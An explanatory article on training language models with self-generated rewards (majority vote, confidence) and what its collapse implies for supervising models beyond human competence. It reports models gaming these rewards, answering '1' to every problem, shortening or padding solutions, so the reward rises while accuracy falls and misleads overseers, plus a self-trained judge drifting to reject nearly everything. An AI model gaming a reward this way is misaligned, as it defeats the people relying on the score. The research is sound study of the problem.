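# What self-reward collapse implies for supervising AI models beyond human competence

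## Training a model on its own agreement and confidence

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers fit the network to a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions or write programs well. The most productive recent form of this further training needs an answer key. In 2025, several research groups ran it without one and rewarded models for agreeing with themselves or for being confident. Accuracy rose, sometimes by a lot, then fell while the reward kept rising.

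That result matters beyond competition maths because developers want to train and supervise models on questions whose answers no person or program can check. The model's own output is the easiest evidence to get there. How far anyone should rely on it depends on why the training fails.

### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. The version now standard for reasoning is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. For each question in the training set, a program samples 8 to 64 full solutions from the model and compares each solution's final answer with the label, an answer that the trainers trust to be correct. A solution scores 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions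 above the average more probable and solutions below it less probable.

For some tasks, a verifier replaces the label. A verifier is a procedure outside the trained model that checks an answer, such as a proof checker or the tests a piece of code must pass.

If the solutions in a group are all right or all wrong, each score equals the average, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model doesn't change. The model therefore learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Even with a perfect answer key, each update selects among solutions that the model can already produce, if only occasionally.

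The method works very well where answers can be checked, as with competition problems that somebody has already solved, but it is limited by the need for reliable labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that human-written labels for hard problems are expensive, and that reliable labels become increasingly hard to get once a model matches or surpasses the experts in a field. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that grading also gets harder, because solutions grow longer, many tasks have several acceptable outcomes, and graders near the limit of expert ability may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

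Verifiers extend this limit, since a compiler or a proof checker works as well on a strong model's output as on a weak one's. But most questions have no such checker, including whether a research plan is good or a disputed diagnosis is correct. For these, one remaining option is to derive the reward from the model itself.

### Two rewards that need no answer key

An intrinsic signal is a score that a program computes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without labels or a verifier. Self-rewarded training is reinforcement learning that uses such a score as its reward. Most research on it uses two kinds of intrinsic signal.

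The majority-vote reward uses the model's most frequent answer as the label. The program samples a group of solutions and gives 1 to each solution that ends in the most common answer and 0 to the others. The rest of the training loop is unchanged, and the method needs no extra computation because label-based training already samples the same group of solutions.

The confidence reward uses probabilities instead of votes. It scores a solution highly when the model assigned high probability to the tokens as it wrote them. One common version averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, so the score is 0 for complete certainty and becomes more negative as the model becomes less certain.

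Take a small question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. Someone who forgets the overlap gets 53. Suppose a model produces these eight solutions, with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Solution | Final answer | Majority-vote reward | Typical token probability | Confidence reward |
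|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 47 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 47 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 47 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 47 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 53 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 53 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 46 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Under the majority vote, the average reward is 5/8, so each answer of 47 scores 0.375 above the average and each other answer scores 0.625 below it. The true label would give the same rewards in this example.

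The confidence reward instead gives its highest scores to the two solutions that end in 53, because adding 33 and 20 is short, fluent arithmetic. Training would push the model hardest towards those solutions. The agreement and confidence rewards can favor different answers, and neither has to favor the correct one.

If the counts are swapped, so that five solutions give 53, two give 47 and one gives 46, the majority-vote reward favours the five that forgot the overlap and penalises both correct solutions. A label would put the two correct solutions 0.75 above the average and the other six 0.25 below. This is a wrong consensus, a wrong answer that most of the samples share, and it is common on hard problems. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, reports that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are frequently in the minority, so the vote systematically undervalues them.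 *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the same problem with confidence. A model that is confidently wrong gives its own mistake too much credit, and training then reinforces the mistake.

If all eight solutions to a question agree, the vote gives each a reward of 1. Each reward then equals the average, so the question provides no training signal. Training on votes makes the model's answers to each question more uniform, whether or not they become more correct. The signal therefore shrinks as training continues.

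Confidence rewards come in several formulas, and the choice matters. He and colleagues list five. Some score each step, either by how far the next-token probabilities are from an even spread (*self-certainty*) or by how concentrated they are (*token-level entropy*). Another is the average logarithm in the table. The crudest multiplies all the token probabilities together, so a model can raise its reward just by writing less. At a steady 0.9 per token, a solution of 50 tokens scores nearly 200 times as high as one of 100 tokens.

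### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of what happens next. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters and no instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition maths problems. One run used the true answers and another used the majority vote. They measured accuracy on three sets of problems from American school competitions, sampling 32 solutions to each problem.

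For a while, the run without labels did as well as the run with them, or better, on all three tests. Then test accuracy fell, as did the share of rewards that matched those a true label would have given. The majority-vote reward kept rising as the model agreed with itself more and more. This stage of self-rewarded training is called collapse: the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so anyone watching only the reward would think the run was going well.

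He and colleagues first suspected that their settings were causing the collapse. They tuned four of them, including the number of solutions per question and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, across five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every configuration eventually degraded, some much later than others. When they combined the most stable choices in one long run, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 training steps, after roughly four passes through the problems. They read this as a possible sign of a fundamental limit. However, the long run used one small model and one collection of problems, and they saw no collapse on very small training sets.

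The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty decayed slowly. The product of probabilities drove the model to ever shorter answers, as expected from the arithmetic above. The two rewards based on average entropy led the model to pad its solutions with repeated text, because a phrase that has just appeared is easy to predict. In each case the model found an easy way to score well that had nothing to do with the problem.

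Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern about ten months earlier in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and their results show how far the decay can go. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model already specialised in mathematics, by majority vote over 32 solutions per problem. On about 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, and on 919 past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, training by vote worked about as well as training on true answers, as measured on held-out tests. At its peak, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. In an October 2025 revision, they reported performance comparable to label-based training on four base models, so the early parity is not specific to one model.

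On the harder DAPO problems, however, accuracy peaked between 400 and 600 steps, at about three quarters of what label-based training eventually reached, and then dropped. As accuracy dropped, the reward jumped, and so did a measure of how far the model's probabilities had moved from those of the original model. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

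Shafayat and colleagues explain this by noting that the vote compares answers to a question only with each other, not with the question itself. A model that answers "1" to everything therefore agrees with itself on every problem and gets the maximum reward. Solving the problems would also produce agreement, but that is harder to do on difficult material. The argument shows that this degenerate solution exists, but not that training must find it or how soon, and people disagree about both.

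The revised paper also contains the most encouraging result for self-rewarded training. On synthetic tasks generated at graded levels of difficulty, a curriculum let the model keep progressing from easier tasks to harder ones without labels. The idea is that practice at one level makes the model's majority answer mostly right at the next. Synthetic tasks suit this unusually well because the steps between levels can be small and regular. Real problems beyond human competence do not come sorted this way, and nobody could say for certain which level a given problem belongs to.

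In all these experiments, the researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from training and kept them for measurement. That is the only reason anyone could plot the fall in accuracy. On questions that nobody can grade, the same run would produce a rising reward and no accuracy curve to compare it with.

### A different "model collapse"

Both groups sometimes call their result "model collapse", a term other researchers already used for a different problem. In the older sense, developers train each new model on text the previous one wrote. Each generation copies the last imperfectly, and rare material disappears first. That process has no reward for a model to exploit. Self-rewarded training instead updates a single model many times, using a score that selects some of its outputs over others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that their training never fits the model directly to generated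 text, and they leave open how far the older findings carry over. Remedies for the older problem, such as mixing in new human writing, therefore need separate evidence before anyone applies them here. From here on, "collapse" means only the divergence between reward and accuracy.

### Drawing out knowledge and adding it

Much of the argument over these results is about whether training taught the model something new or only elicited what it already knew, meaning it got the model to state or use that knowledge. In the table above, a single solution from the model is right five times in eight, while the vote over all eight is right. Training on the vote can make single solutions as accurate as the vote, which is a real improvement for a user who asks once, but the information was already in the samples before training.

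When the majority answer is wrong, a label adds information that counting the samples cannot supply. If five of eight solutions give 53 and two give 47, for example, the label marks 47 as correct. This is outside evidence, meaning any information about correctness that does not come from the model in training.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on the unlabelled test problems themselves, then compared its majority answers with the original model's, each taken over 32 samples. The trained model did better, but by a limited margin. This suggests that much of the early gain comes from the model learning to give in one sample the answer that used to take a vote over 32. Copying the vote does not explain the trained model's small advantage in that comparison.

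He and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards can elicit existing knowledge but cannot keep creating new capabilities. They support this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, majority-vote training ends in pure sharpening, in which probability moves onto the answers the model was already most likely to give. The synthetic curriculum is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. A model that ends up solving tasks it could not solve at the start has gained an ability in the ordinary sense, even if every training step only strengthened an answer that was already the most likely one.

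### Training on a signal and checking with it

An operator can also use agreement as a check without training on it. For example, the operator might sample eight answers to a question, see a five-to-three split, and send the question to a specialist. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever relation exists between agreement and correctness also stays the same. The operator can measure that relation on questions with known answers and rely on it for similar ones.

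Training on the vote can weaken the link between agreement and accuracy. Each update makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well, whether or not it is correct. This produced the shrinking solutions, the padded ones and the universal answer of 1. In the runs by He and colleagues, the reward matched the truth less well as training went on, which is worse than merely ceasing to be useful once the model had nothing more to learn. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to ask both what grounds a reward and how that grounding behaves under optimisation. A good correlation between agreement and accuracy, measured before training starts, answers only the first question.

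A signal that fails as a training target can still work as a check. The original Qwen model's vote was as accurate after the collapsed run as before it, because the original model had not changed. A supervisor who gives up on self-rewarded training may still gain a lot from asking an unchanged model the same question 32 times and taking the vote.

Researchers who accept these measurements draw three different conclusions from them. Some think a score that comes only from a model's own outputs cannot add knowledge, so training on it can only strengthen the model's existing answers and fails wherever those answers are wrong. Others attribute collapse to the training setup, such as the choice of problems and the length of training, and think better choices can delay or prevent it. A third group thinks supervision does not need to add knowledge, because a model beyond human competence already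 knows much of what people want from it, and the supervisor's job is to draw out that knowledge.

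## The case that such signals cannot add knowledge

Two arguments support the view that a model cannot learn anything new from its own outputs. One is a theorem about majority voting, proved by He and colleagues, that describes where the probabilities end up when a model is updated repeatedly on a single question. The other is a much older result from information theory that covers every loop in which a model learns only from itself, whatever the reward. People tend to cite the two together, but they have different weak points.

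### What a vote does to the odds

He and colleagues start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the trainer maximises the average reward for the model's answers minus β times a drift term. The drift term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. When β is small, the model may move far from the reference for a small gain in reward.

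This problem has a well-known exact solution. For any solution y that the model might write, the best new probability is

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(reward of y ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the exponential takes only two values. The update multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then divides everything by Z. Add up all the solutions that end in the majority answer and call their total share p. Then

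new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

One update, if it reaches the optimum, multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). Real training takes a single gradient step per round and stops short of the optimum, so e^(1/β) is the most that one update can multiply the odds by.

Suppose this time that the model answers the counting question with the wrong number, 53, in 40% of its solutions and the right one, 47, in 35%. The remaining 25% end in other numbers. Let β be 1, so the factor is e, about 2.72, and suppose every update reaches its optimum.

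| Updates | 53 (wrong, first majority) | 47 (right) | Everything else | 47, if a label set the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 59% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 92% |

The wrong answer wins because it starts with a five-point lead. The vote treats a correct minority answer like any other minority answer, so the right answer shrinks in proportion to the others and stays 1.4 times as common as all of them together. The last column uses the same formula with the same β, and the label changes only which answer the trainer multiplies, from the most common one to the right one.

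If the updates continue, the policy (the model's distribution over solutions) converges on its first majority answer, 53. Solutions ending in 47 disappear, while those ending in 53 keep their original proportions relative to one another. The probability that a solution does not end in 53 shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update, which in the ideal case is e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 here.

### What the proof takes for granted

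The theorem needs two assumptions, which He and colleagues call majority stability and effective learning. Majority stability means that the answer that wins the first vote wins every later vote. Effective learning means that each update raises the majority answer's share. The full proof uses a stronger version of effective learning, in which every update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Without this, the share could keep rising but never pass 50%, for example by going from 40% to 45% to 47.5% and halving its gain each time.

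They tested both assumptions on four problems, training on one at a time and drawing 1,024 solutions per step so that chance had little effect on the vote. The most common answer never changed. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and by step 50 was between 98.5% and 99.8% on all four problems, though one of these answers had started with under 7% of the samples. The model became nearly certain of its answers without ever being told whether they were right.

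Ordinary runs draw about eight solutions per question, so luck matters. In the example above, 47 gets more votes than 53 in about 36% of groups of eight, and the two tie in another 16%. The reward will often go to the right answer in the early rounds, and a few such rounds in a row could put 47 ahead for good. This weakens the theorem as a prediction about any particular question. But luck doesn't help much as a source of knowledge, since it can also knock out a right answer that was narrowly ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), a study of how majority-vote training locks in an answer, groups voting with rewards for confidence, low entropy and consistency, and concludes that all of them reinforce what the model already prefers.

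The proof also relies on a less visible assumption, that the trainer penalizes each update only for drift from the model that the previous update produced. This is why the gains compound. If the trainer always penalized drift from the original model, the table would stop at its second row, with 53 stuck at 64%. A strict enough penalty of this kind would therefore prevent the convergence, though it would also hold a correct majority answer down to 64%. He and colleagues used no drift penalty in their default runs. The one they tried had a β of 0.005, which allows a factor of e^200 in the formula above and so imposes no real restraint. It is not surprising that it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

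### Twenty-five problems and five rewards

The cleanest experimental support comes from training on single questions. He et al. randomly picked 25 problems from a 500-problem subset of MATH and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one for 100 passes, using the average log-probability of a solution as the reward. They checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next token, before and during training.

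On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. On the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The two corrections fit the theory. On those problems, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the model already scored the right solution highly and training pulled the greedy answer towards it. On the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring sample switched back and forth between right and wrong.

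This is good evidence that the signal amplifies the answers the model already favors and seldom corrects them, at least for a small model and this one confidence reward. The design also prevents practice on one question from affecting answers to others, although people normally expect a learner to improve through such practice.

The comparison of five intrinsic signals covers ordinary training on many problems. The team tuned each signal separately, so no signal did worse merely because its settings suited another, and they still found the three patterns of failure described earlier: slow decay, ever shorter answers and repetitive padding. In the tuning runs, voting over 32 solutions collapsed within 180 steps and voting over 16 within 220, while groups of eight or fewer stayed stable through a full pass over the data. This is hard to explain if unreliable votes cause the collapse, because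 larger groups give a more dependable majority and should have lasted longer. He and colleagues explain that a larger vote pushes more consistently towards the majority answer and so speeds up the sharpening.

The conclusion that every method eventually fails is a little stronger than these results support. Self-certainty held steady at every group size and did not collapse with the drift penalty added. But it improved the model very little, so this exception is consistent with the view that such signals cannot add knowledge.

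The three failure patterns fit the sharpening theorem less well than He and colleagues suggest. Their proof sketch extends the theorem to most of the other rewards by assuming that a more probable solution always earns a higher reward. That holds for the product of token probabilities but not for their average. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a higher average than a 10-token solution at 0.8, but the model is about 4,000 times less likely to write it. A model that pads its solutions with repeated text has moved away from the solutions it was originally most likely to write, towards ones that the formula scores well. This failure is serious, but it comes from a flaw in the formula and is little evidence of whether the model has run out of things to learn.

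### Better and worse than the first vote

If the theorem described everything that happens in majority-vote training, accuracy on the training questions would settle at the share of questions on which the first vote was right. Some real runs have ended above that level and others below it.

In an appendix, He and colleagues report the result that came out higher than predicted. They used majority vote to train two specialised maths models for 100 passes over the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, then compared single samples from the trained models with majority votes from the untrained ones.

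| Model | Untrained, vote over 1,024 samples | Trained by vote, single samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

More samples would not have closed the gap, because the untrained models' votes had levelled off by about 32. The 17-point gap is only about five problems on a 30-problem test, but it means the majority answer changed from wrong to right on several problems without any labels. Shafayat and colleagues found the same effect, by a smaller margin, in their version of this comparison. In the same appendix, He and colleagues conclude that training lets the model solve a broader range of problems, but their main text concludes that intrinsic rewards amplify existing preferences and do not discover new knowledge. Both can be true only if "existing knowledge" includes answers that the model did not favour in any vote before training,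 and a definition that loose makes it hard to say what result would refute the claim.

The model that fell below the prediction ended up answering "1" to everything. Since "1" cannot have been its initial majority answer on thousands of different problems, sharpening alone did not cause the collapse.

Both misses must come from something the theorem leaves out, and the obvious candidate is that training on one problem changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) criticises the existing theory for treating each problem as if it sharpened separately towards its own first majority, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) instead judges the reward's errors across a whole batch of problems. The theorem still describes the pressure on each question, which nearly always decides the outcome when nothing else acts on the question, as in the 25 single-problem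 runs.

### The argument from information

The second argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. If Z depends on X only through D, then Z contains at most as much information about X as D does. This argument does not involve votes, penalties or step sizes.

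Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to systems in which a model writes its own questions, answers them and trains on the result. Let X be the ability the model is trying to acquire. The current model generates data, and a training procedure turns the current model plus that data into the next one. If neither step uses any signal about X apart from the current model, and the random numbers used in sampling are unrelated to X, then the next model contains at most as much information about X as the current one. They call this Generative Containment. It holds for any generation and training methods that meet these assumptions, so better engineering of the loop cannot get around it.

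Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a compact proof and a useful extension. Write I(X; D) for the information that the data D carries about X, and I(X; Z | D) for what the trained model Z adds once you already know D. The information in D and Z together breaks down in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

In a closed loop, the model Z gets all its information about the task X from the data D, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. Since I(X; D | Z) cannot be negative, I(X; Z) is at most I(X; D). An outside signal S, such as a proof checker's verdicts, raises the limit on the next model by I(X; S | Z), the information S carries about the task beyond what the current model Z already contains. If the signal only repeats what the model already contains, this term is zero and the loop is still closed.

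Randomness doesn't add knowledge to a closed loop. A thousand varied samples may well include the right solution, but random sampling gives no information about which one it is. Li and colleagues describe successful training as random exploration followed by selection by an outside signal.

They also report a case from their own work outside maths. They trained a judge model to infer a user's requirements from the conversation and decide whether replies met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own previous judgments. Although the replies stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer at each iteration until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual critiques still looked reasonable. The account is brief and gives no figures, but it shows a model's standards drifting without an external check, which is more worrying for supervision than a maths model losing some of its ability in algebra.

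Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, observe that if a successor model learns only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Nothing in the process marks a departure from that copy as an improvement. Voting does push the model towards more agreement, but Zenil and colleagues argue that a rising score based on votes may reflect only growing agreement within the model.

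### Information held and information within reach

The inequality is a theorem, so the dispute is over what it applies to and how much it forbids.

The inequality does not predict collapse. It allows a closed loop to keep all its information forever, and Li and colleagues need a further premise, that finite samples and imperfect training lose a little each time, to call collapse the expected outcome. Wang and colleagues are more careful, and write that the inequality does not describe how a model uses its information or what happens when it runs out. In their main example, a system built on Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.0% on 500 held-out maths problems after four rounds and fell to 28.9% by round fifteen, and the share of problems that at least one of eight samples solved fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. An appendix explains that this particular run graded its answers against the true ones, so the loop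 had outside evidence and the inequality cannot explain the decline.

Real self-rewarded training may also not be closed. In the system that Wang and colleagues study, the model writes the questions, but in the majority-vote experiments people wrote them. Competition problems give the model outside information even when the reward comes from the model alone, because somebody thought each problem solvable, chose the conditions that matter and arranged for a tidy answer.

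The deepest objection is that the inequality counts all the information in the model's parameters, while a user cares about the information in its answers. For a maths problem, the first can be complete while the second is zero. The wording of the counting question fixes the answer at 47, so anyone who has the question already has, in the inequality's terms, complete information about the answer and only needs to calculate it. The inequality therefore doesn't limit how much a model can improve on such questions.

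*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this objection into a definition. The definition starts with a set V of prediction rules that an observer can use. It compares the rule in V that best predicts Y without seeing X with the rule in V that best predicts Y after seeing X. The usable information that X holds about Y for that observer is the drop in average surprise between the two, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

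One example is an encrypted message whose public key everyone knows. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same information in the ordinary sense. The encrypted version is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it makes it useful to that reader without adding any new information about the world.

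Zenil and colleagues, who fully accept the inequality, make the same point with a search for a single 1 hidden among 1,024 positions. Finding the 1 provides 10 bits of information. Inspecting half the positions yields 5.5 bits on average, and inspecting all of them yields all 10, although the data are the same in both cases. They conclude that a bound on total information does little to distinguish one method from another, because the bound is the same for every method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) continues this line with a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It treats the rule that deterministic processing adds no information as one of three apparent paradoxes that such a measure resolves.

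Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply the idea to training. They concede that self-improvement cannot create information, but argue that it can still help because a model is often better at scoring a response than at producing it. Computing the probability of a finished response is easy, while finding the most probable response can be intractable because there are so many to search. In experiments with seven models on six tasks, they drew 50 responses, kept the one that the model rated most probable, and often got better accuracy than from greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the selected responses then let a model achieve some of this gain with a single response. The scores came from the original model, which stayed frozen, so the target did not move during training as it does in the runs that collapse.

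Defenders of the "cannot add knowledge" view can reasonably reply that decryption makes a message readable because the key is correct. Taking a vote or picking the most confident answer is also a computation, but it brings out the truth only where the vote or the confidence already favors it. Huang and colleagues state that their framework assumes the most probable response is a useful one, and they prove that this kind of fine-tuning also needs the original model to give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them.

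Processing adds no information, and it can make existing information harder for a later checker to recover. In the earlier example, the model answers 53 with 40% probability and 47, the correct answer, with 35%. Before training, a specialist who reads eight samples has a 97% chance of finding the correct answer among them. After three ideal updates, that chance falls to about 28%.

The strict claim therefore holds best for questions whose answers depend on facts that neither the model nor the question contains, such as whether an untested drug works, because voting cannot supply a trial result. When an answer follows from what the model already has, the inequality leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the issue is whether the signal favors correct answers. Unfortunately for supervisors, a proof checker can often verify such deductions anyway. Much of what nobody can check, such as a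 disputed diagnosis or a promising research plan, depends partly on facts about the world, and the argument from information is strongest there.

### What the holders conclude for supervision

He and colleagues look to rewards that do not depend on the model's own state for continued progress, with verifiers as the main example. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the capacity to check answers is the bottleneck, and that extending it may matter more than adding data or computing power. They name open-ended writing, subtle safety judgments and creative work as areas where checking is hard. They think the loop in these areas either stays closed or depends on human rubrics and model judges, which are noisier and may drift along with the model under training.

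Their practical advice for those areas is to hold the judge fixed. They count a frozen judge as an outside signal, and it would probably have prevented the drift in their own example. But holding the judge fixed doesn't necessarily add information. If the judge is a copy of the original model, everything the trained model knows came from that original, so by their own formula the two together can never hold more information about the task than the original did. A frozen copy can stop a model from getting worse than its starting point in this respect, but the model can go beyond that point only if the judge knows something it doesn't.

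A supervisor who cannot check any answers can use agreement and confidence to see which answer the model leans towards, but training on these signals makes that leaning look like certainty. At the start of the counting example, a supervisor who sampled the model would have seen a 53 to 47 split and known that the question was contested. Three updates later, the same supervisor would see 93% agreement on the wrong answer.

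## The case that collapse comes from the training setup

People who blame the training setup point to experiments in which a different set of problems, a different starting model or a different update rule avoided collapse. Neither the voting theorem nor the data processing inequality explains why a model would fall far below its starting point, as happened with the model that ended up answering 1 to every problem.

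### The number of problems

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from He and colleagues, who reject it. They drew random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each subset by majority vote. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

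Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Too much repetition of individual problems can't be the cause of the collapse.

He and colleagues think that training on a small set of problems causes only local overfitting, in which the model learns isolated facts about those problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured how far the model's probabilities had drifted from the original model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). After 600 steps, the drift was 0.057 on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

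Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples, and trained on them. After about 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers. Accuracy still rose on two tests outside the training set, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. If training on 32 problems changes the answers to other problems, the updates aren't local.

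It's also unclear how much we can conclude from stability on a set this small. The model soon agreed with itself on all 32 problems, so learning more or less stopped. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, they saw the same thing, with reward and accuracy rising together and then levelling off. That gain is useful but bounded, and it doesn't show that the model could keep improving.

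### The starting model

The choice of model matters at least as much. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. The share of rewards that matched the true labels fell almost to zero by step 200 with the base model, but stayed above 80% for the whole run with the fine-tuned model.

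In Meta's Llama family, the base model failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. But fine-tuning doesn't always help, since the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached full agreement with itself by about step 180, much like its base version.

The comparison supports both sides. The same reward on the same problems gave opposite results, so collapse isn't a fixed property of the reward. But before the self-rewarded training began, the stable model had already learned from a large amount of a better model's reasoning, which is outside evidence.

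In both size comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner, which is a bad sign for supervising very capable models. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 lasted longer than the 4-billion one, and a 3-billion-parameter maths model built on Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion version. But these are two pairs of small models, so they are weak evidence about systems hundreds of times larger.

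Some ordinary settings also had large effects. He and colleagues sampled solutions to 64 problems at a time. Training was most stable when they applied all 64 problems' rewards in one update. When they applied them one problem at a time, the later rewards were for solutions sampled before the earlier updates had changed the model, and training collapsed within 20 steps. Of these settings, the number of problems per update least fits their view that collapse isn't an engineering problem, and they offer no theory of why it should matter.

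### A bias that every problem feeds

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) offers a mechanism for collapse. All problems share the network's parameters, and some of those parameters push every answer in the same direction, such as towards short answers or a particular number. A preference specific to one problem receives only that problem's share of the training signal, 1/N of the total for N problems, while a common bias receives signal from all of them.

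Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers, say yes and no. Let z be the log-odds of yes, so z = 0 means 50% and positive values favour yes. For problem i,

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i is a parameter that belongs to that problem alone, v is a parameter that all problems share, and λ (lambda) is how strongly v affects each answer. An update on one problem moves every other problem's log-odds by λ² times as much as it moves its own u. With λ = 0.1, that is 1%.

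Suppose the model samples three answers to each problem. A unanimous vote changes nothing. If the answers split two to one, the update pushes the log-odds by a fixed amount towards the answer with two votes. When the favoured answer has probability p, a split in its favour has probability 3p²(1 − p) and a split against it has probability 3p(1 − p)². The average push is proportional to the difference, so, dropping the constant,

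F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is zero at p = 50%, reaches its maximum F* = 0.096 at p = 79%, and falls back to zero as the model becomes certain.

Suppose the model favours yes on half the problems and no on the other half, with equal confidence, so their pushes on v cancel. If sampling luck then tips v slightly towards yes, the model becomes a little more confident on the yes problems and a little less confident on the no problems. Below 79%, more confidence means a stronger push, so the yes problems now push harder than the no problems, and v moves further towards yes. Above 79%, more confidence means a weaker push, and the bias fades.

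So there is a race. The bias grows until the model has become confident on the individual problems, and that takes longer when there are more of them, because each gets a smaller share of the signal. The log-odds of a problem rise in proportion to F/N, while the bias grows at a rate proportional to λ² times the slope of F, whatever N is. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up from the starting confidence to the 79% mark gives the total growth of the bias:

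growth = (F* ÷ F(a))^(λ²N)

Here a is the initial confidence, meaning the size of the log-odds at the start, and F(a) is the push at that confidence. If the growth is large enough, a chance imbalance becomes a shift big enough to flip the answers on the minority side, and the model ends up giving one answer to everything. In Ding's simulations the tipping point was a growth of about e^2.6, or 13-fold. Solving for N gives the critical number of problems:

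N = 2.6 / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

The table applies this with λ = 0.1.

| Initial confidence a | Probability of the favoured answer | F(a) | ln[F*/F(a)] | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.025 | 1.36 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.058 | 0.51 | about 500 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.091 | 0.057 | about 4,500 |
| above 1.32 | above 79% | – | – | no limit |

At a = 0.5, a set of 100 problems multiplies the initial bias by 1.7, a set of 500 by 13, and a set of 1,000 by about 170. Raising confidence from 62% to 73% allows nine times as many problems. This would explain why the fine-tuned Qwen model did not collapse, if fine-tuning had made it more certain of its answers at the start. The base models in that comparison did start out less certain.

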